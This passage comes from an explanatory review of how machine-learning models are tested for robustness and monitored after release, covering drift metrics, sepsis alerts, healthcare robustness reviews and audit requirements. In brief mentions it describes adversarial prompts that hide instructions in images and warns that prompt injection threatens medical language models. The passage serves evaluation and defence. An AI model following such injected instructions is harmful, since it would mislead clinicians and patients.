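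The forecasts also cover only part of OpenAI's traffic, because the researchers excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and requests that came through other companies' software. Within the traffic they covered, misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's time in use than between successive models, possibly in part because OpenAI changed the instructions that accompany the model. A forecast made at release can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same.

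Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. In a test on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, researchers had a second model imitate the tools' responses, then asked a third model to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. At first, the third model chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the second model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and records of earlier tool responses. If the two were indistinguishable, the expected rate would be 50%.

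Outsiders cannot see private conversations, but they can use public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines forecasts made this way. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would behave better. They are useful for an independent assessor's rough check, but not for a claim that allows little error.

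### Monitoring after release

*Drift* is distribution shift that develops over time. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients but 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set ran eleven months later than the first, so the patients or the disease may have changed. But the two sets overlap for most of a year, and the random division of the data into training and test images can also affect the score. The researchers therefore redrew the training set 200 times to see how much the score varied.

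A drift detector compares recent inputs with the inputs from the original test. Suppose 10% of a clinic's photographs were dark during the test and 30% are dark now. One common measure, the population stability index, multiplies the change in each category's share by the logarithm of the ratio of the shares and adds the results:

$$(0.30-0.10)\ln\frac{0.30}{0.10} + (0.70-0.90)\ln\frac{0.70}{0.90} \approx 0.27.$$

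A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift. A value that high is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that accuracy has fallen, because the model may read dark photographs well. Accuracy can also fall without triggering an alarm if the inputs look the same but their relation to the outcome has changed. For example, borrowers with the same incomes and debts may default more often after interest rates rise.

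Measuring accuracy requires correct answers, or labels, which can arrive late. If a lender counts defaults over a year, it has to wait a year to learn whether a prediction was right. It can look at early defaults instead. Suppose 2% of borrowers normally default within three months and 10% within a year. If 3% of this spring's borrowers default within three months, the lender might expect 15% to default within the year. This estimate assumes that the timing of defaults hasn't changed. If the same borrowers are merely defaulting sooner, the yearly rate will still be 10%.

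Several methods estimate accuracy without waiting for labels. The simplest averages the model's confidence, so a model that is 90% confident on average should be right 90% of the time. This works only if that confidence is still well calibrated on the new data, which is doubtful after a shift. The calibration slope is 1 when actual risk rises in step with predicted risk. In Zech and colleagues' study, it ranged from 0.047 to 10.4 across combinations of hospitals. Another method reweights old test results to match the new mix of inputs. It assumes that the model's accuracy on each kind of input hasn't changed and that the old test included every kind now in use.

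A monitor can also work backwards from the number of alerts, if it assumes that the model still catches the same share of sick patients and wrongly flags the same share of healthy ones. Take Emory's sepsis figures, where the model flags 60% of visits with sepsis and 6% of the others. With sepsis in 3.5% of visits, it flags about 8% of all visits. Suppose that rises to 12%. Under the assumption, the sepsis rate $\pi$ must satisfy

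$$0.60\,\pi + 0.06\,(1-\pi) = 0.12, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi \approx 11\%.$$

In that case, sepsis has become three times as common and 56% of the alerts are right. But a faulty laboratory machine could produce the same 12% by raising the share of wrongly flagged visits from 6% to about 10%. Sepsis would be no more common than before, and fewer than one alert in five would be right. Doctors cannot tell an outbreak from a broken machine by counting alerts, but they could by reviewing a random sample of them. A sample of 400 visits is enough to estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within three percentage points.

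### What field data leave out

Field data often contain labels for only some of the cases. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have, so it cannot count the model's wrong rejections. The sepsis study of 2026 had a similar problem, because it counted patients as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If nobody treated a patient's sepsis and the model missed it too, the records would show a correct prediction.

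A model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose it correctly predicts that 100 patients will get worse, and prompt treatment prevents this in 60 of them. Only 40 of the predictions now look correct, so effective treatment makes the model appear less accurate. Sepsis alerts can also make a model appear more accurate than it is. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their 2026 results. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals, which had already been using alerts from the old model, switched to the new one. This suggests that the effect was small. Running a new model without showing its alerts to doctors would avoid the problem, but these hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

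Many failures never become public. Hospitals commonly install sepsis models without validating them on their own patients, and more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. In the traffic-sign study, the researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car had failed to detect the altered stop signs, so owners of that car cannot learn from the paper that the problem affects them.

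The published cases are also a poor guide to how far performance usually falls. Suppose 100 hospitals use a model and its AUC drops by 0.02 on average, but only the ten hospitals with drops of more than 0.10 publish their results. Readers would overestimate the average drop by a factor of more than five. If a developer published only its successes, readers would underestimate the drop. To estimate the typical drop, researchers would have to choose the hospitals before anyone knew the results and publish the figures from all of them.

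## What reviews and surveys find about testing practice

Selective publication also distorts what outsiders know about how people test models. A systematic review reduces the problem because reviewers fix their selection rules before reading the studies, but it still leaves out tests that companies keep private. Such reviews can show which changes testers try and which they neglect, but not how models perform. For example, if half of all papers on X-ray models included a test with blurred images, readers still wouldn't know how many of the models passed.

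### Eight meanings of "robust" in healthcare

A scoping review maps what a field has studied without pooling the results. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, searched three databases in March 2023, screened several thousand records and kept 274. They found that researchers used "robustness" for eight different things:

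- input perturbations and alterations, such as noise or blur
- missing data, such as a laboratory test that nobody ordered
- label noise, meaning wrong or uncertain labels in the training data
- imbalanced data, where one outcome is much rarer than another
- feature extraction and selection, or whether results hold when the developer picks different input variables
- model specification and learning, such as whether performance stays steady under different training settings
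- external data and domain shift, such as a new scanner or patient group
- adversarial attacks

Several of these eight kinds of robustness concern how a developer builds the model rather than the conditions in which it is used. A cancer model based on gene activity can be robust to changes in its training settings and still fail on samples from another laboratory. Hospital staff who read in a paper that a model is "robust" therefore have to find out which kinds the researchers tested.

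Balendran and colleagues counted 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and robustness concept. Input perturbations were the robustness concept in 27% of them, and imbalanced data in 3%. The table shows some of the concepts researchers addressed for each data type.

| Data type | Share of all combinations | Concepts addressed, as a share of that data type |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 31.7% | Label noise 23%, adversarial attacks 22% |
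| Omics (large-scale measurements of genes, proteins and other molecules) | 20.0% | Feature extraction and selection 22% |
| Features computed from images | 16.0% | Feature extraction and selection 33% |
| Clinical data | 15.6% | Missing data 20% |
| Physiological signals, such as heart recordings | 7.8% | Adversarial attacks 7% |

Deep learning accounted for about half of the combinations and was the only type of model with studies of all eight concepts. It was also the only type tested with adversarial attacks, which made up 15% of its combinations.

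Some of this unevenness is reasonable, because clinical records often have gaps and a developer working with thousands of gene measurements has to choose among them. But studies of omics data covered only five of the eight concepts. Nearly half of all combinations came from lung medicine, gynaecology and neurology. Balendran and colleagues attribute this to free public datasets, such as one with 108,948 chest X-rays. The amount of testing in a specialty may therefore depend more on how easy its data are to get than on how much harm a failure would do.

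The percentages also depend on how the reviewers searched and counted. A paper that tests several kinds of model can add several combinations to the count. The search relied mostly on the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", so it may have missed work that used terms like "stability" or "reliability" instead. The reviewers excluded papers that only proposed a new attack, which lowers the count for adversarial attacks. They also excluded papers that used "robust" without a clear meaning, so the review doesn't measure how common such vague claims are.

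### Clinical plausibility of tests for medical language models

The 2023 search predates most research on medical language models. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, cover that research up to September 2025. They narrowed 9,440 articles to 33 studies, 27 of them from 2025. Two physicians then judged whether each study's tests resembled something that could happen in a clinic.

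They counted a test as plausible if a practising clinician could ask the question in the course of routine work. The information in it didn't have to be correct, because patients misremember things and colleagues make mistakes at handover. The physicians rejected a test for one of three reasons:

- *Intentional misrepresentation*: the prompt tries to deceive the model, for instance by asking it to explain why a wrong answer is right or by hiding instructions in an image.
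- *Workflow violation*: the input takes a form that no clinic uses. A record that says "not documented" is plausible, but one in which a program has replaced the key medical terms with an artificial marker is not.
- *Attribute mutation*: the tester changes a basic fact about the patient, such as their sex, without a clinical reason.

Eleven studies passed, three had both plausible and implausible tests, and 19 failed, 15 of them for intentional misrepresentation. The next table breaks down the verdicts by kind of test, using counts from the reviewers' list of studies. A misleading prompt contains confusing, incomplete or contradictory information, and an adversarial prompt aims to exploit a weakness in the model.

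| Kind of test | Plausible | Mixed | Not plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts only | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Adversarial prompts only | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Changed clinical context | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Parts of the prompt removed | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The ten studies with only adversarial prompts could hardly have counted as plausible, because Chang and colleagues define such prompts as ones that don't simulate routine clinical uncertainty. Excluding those ten raises the share of plausible studies from a third (11 of 33) to about half (11 of 23), which is still poor for research meant to test medical tools.

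Some of the verdicts are debatable. The study that failed for attribute mutation swapped the patient's gender. No clinician would ask for that change, but the altered record can still describe an ordinary patient, and comparing the two versions can show whether the model treats men and women with the same symptoms differently. For this purpose, it matters more that the altered record is plausible than that the alteration is. The physicians also rejected a study of whether small talk affects ChatGPT's answers to medical licensing questions, which seems harsh, since real consultations include a lot of small talk.

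Chang and colleagues point out that only eight of the 19 studies involving experts in the relevant field were plausible. The proportion was lower still among the other 14 studies, of which three were plausible. Expert involvement may therefore help, although the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

Nearly all of the 33 studies tested models on isolated prompts. A diagnosis usually develops over time, as test results arrive and doctors revise their first guess. A model that answers correctly despite one misleading sentence may still fail to correct an early mistake as new results arrive, and a single-prompt test can't detect that failure.

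Chang and colleagues mapped the methods but did not combine or appraise the results, so their review doesn't establish how often medical models fail. A plausible test may also cover a rare case. For example, a clinician might paste the wrong patient's blood results into a question, but finding out how often that happens would require studying real use.

### Requirements for a robustness audit

When tests vary this much, a robustness audit has to judge whether a given set of them supports a developer's claim. Owotogbe and colleagues have compiled a list of what such an audit should cover. They reduced 2,890 records to 74 studies, derived 43 requirements from them, and asked practitioners to rate each one. Their search required words such as "practitioner" and "interview", so it may have missed purely technical papers.

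The requirements fall into 16 categories under three headings. The human requirements deal with definitions, responsibilities and skills. For example, an audit should state which disturbances and failure modes it covers, justify what it leaves out, and disclose who chose and paid the auditor. The functional requirements, the largest group, cover the checks themselves, including the quality of the test data, the model's behaviour under stress, monitoring after release and the final report. The rest concern the audit process, which should be affordable, adaptable to different fields and understandable to its readers.

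The researchers invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn. Of these, 143 replied (8.31%), and 128 gave usable answers. The survey was open to both researchers and people in industry. Respondents agreed or strongly agreed in 81.20% of their ratings. For 41 of the 43 requirements, at least three-quarters of respondents agreed, and for the other two, at least 60% did.

This agreement is weak evidence that the requirements work. Few people would object to a statement that auditors should check test data for errors, and respondents could agree with it without giving anything up. Because nearly every requirement scored well, the ratings offer little help to an auditor with two weeks and a small budget who must choose between requirements. Respondents were probably also more interested in robustness than the average developer.

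Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits. Researchers could test them by planting known faults in several systems, much as Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples for verifiers, and giving the systems to two groups of auditors, only one of which has the list of requirements. If that group found more of the faults in the same time, the list would have proved useful.

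The final set has a 44th requirement, on external components, which came from the comments of just two respondents. The researchers found support for it when they reread the 74 studies, but no one has rated it. It asks auditors to do three things:

1. Identify the outside models, data, software and services on which the system depends.
2. Assess how a failure or change in any of them could affect the system.
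3. State how a lack of access to them limits the conclusion.

This late addition may matter more than many of the highly rated requirements, because companies often build products on a language model that another company runs. For example, a clinic's triage assistant might send each patient's description to such a model. If an auditor tests the assistant in March and the supplier updates the model in May, the March results describe a system that no longer exists, even though the clinic has changed nothing. The auditor can't prevent this, but can name the model version in the report and state that the conclusion lapses when the version changes.

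### Whether the testing tools are maintained

The testing software is also an outside component. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 free tools on GitHub. They took 11 from an earlier comparison and found the other 17 by checking 334 search results by hand. They called a tool active if somebody had changed its main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools were active, 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining one had archived it, making it read-only.

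This result depends on the cut-off for inactivity. Eleven of the tools had at least one change in 2025, so six of those counted as inactive had changed within the previous 13 months. An inactive tool may also be finished and still work well. Popularity is a poor guide to maintenance. CleverHans, a well-known library of attacks, had the most stars (users' bookmarks) of all 28 tools, but its last change was in 2023. The study gives two different medians for how long a tool lasts before it goes inactive, 40.63 months and 34.7 months. By either estimate, a new tool has about an even chance of being inactive after three or so years.

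An unmaintained testing tool makes an assessment hard to repeat because the software it depends on keeps changing. In an invented example, a hospital measures 58% robust accuracy for an X-ray model in 2024 and wants to repeat the test after the developer retrains the model in 2027. The old tool doesn't run with the current version of PyTorch, the software on which the model is built, so the tester switches to another tool and gets 63%. The retrained model may be more robust, or the new tool may run a weaker attack, for instance because it takes 20 steps by default instead of 100.

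Running the new tool on the old model would show whether the retraining made a measurable difference. If the old model also scores 63%, it made none. This test is possible only if the hospital can still run the old model.

To avoid the problem, Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording a tool's name, exact version and settings, the date, the versions of all supporting software, and whether anyone was maintaining the tool at the time. A team can also save the whole software environment so that the test still runs after its parts are no longer available online.

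A saved environment repeats the old attacks, though, and attackers may have found better ones since. AutoAttack, the fixed suite behind the RobustBench leaderboard, is among the inactive tools. Its scores therefore stay comparable over the years but are weaker evidence about present-day attackers. To repeat an assessment after several years, a tester needs both the old version, to measure how the model has changed, and current attacks, to check whether the claim still holds.

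### Shared faults and disagreements

In both medical reviews and the tool study, testers seem to rely heavily on what is readily available. Public datasets concentrate healthcare research in a few specialties, and ten of the 33 language-model studies used multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score but unlike most clinical work. Most of the tools deal only with adversarial robustness, and 89.1% of the attacks they support are evasion attacks, which alter the input to a finished model. In healthcare research, however, adversarial attacks make up only about 8% of the combinations that Balendran and colleagues counted, far fewer than ordinary input perturbations. A hospital team that starts from the available tools could therefore test for attacks when its main problem is blurred images.

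The imbalance among tools may be smaller than it looks. The researchers took their search terms from the 11 tools they already had, several of them attack libraries, and looked only at the top ten results for each term. They could easily have missed software for other kinds of change. For example, their list does not include the programs that produce ImageNet-C's corruptions.

The studies disagree about how much adversarial attacks matter. Balendran and colleagues write that these attacks usually come from the people who develop or validate a model and do not occur in real clinical settings. Chang and colleagues consider adversarial tests essential for finding technical failures, but want plausible clinical tests alongside them. The audit requirements leave the choice to the auditor, who must state which kinds of change the audit covers.

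Balendran and colleagues' position is reasonable for a scanner whose images never leave the hospital network. It is too strong for a language model that reads referral letters or images from outside, because anyone who can send a file can attempt a prompt injection. Auditors therefore need a threat model for each system before they decide to leave attacks out.

The survey doesn't settle the dispute over general and field-specific standards. In their list, Owotogbe and colleagues call for both standard metrics and tests and thresholds that suit each field, and respondents supported both. Chang and colleagues lean towards field-specific standards, with fewer and more carefully written prompts for each medical specialty. Auditors could at least standardise how they report results. For example, audits of a skin-cancer model and an X-ray model could both give the performance drop with a confidence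 interval, even though the first varies the lighting and the second varies the scanner.
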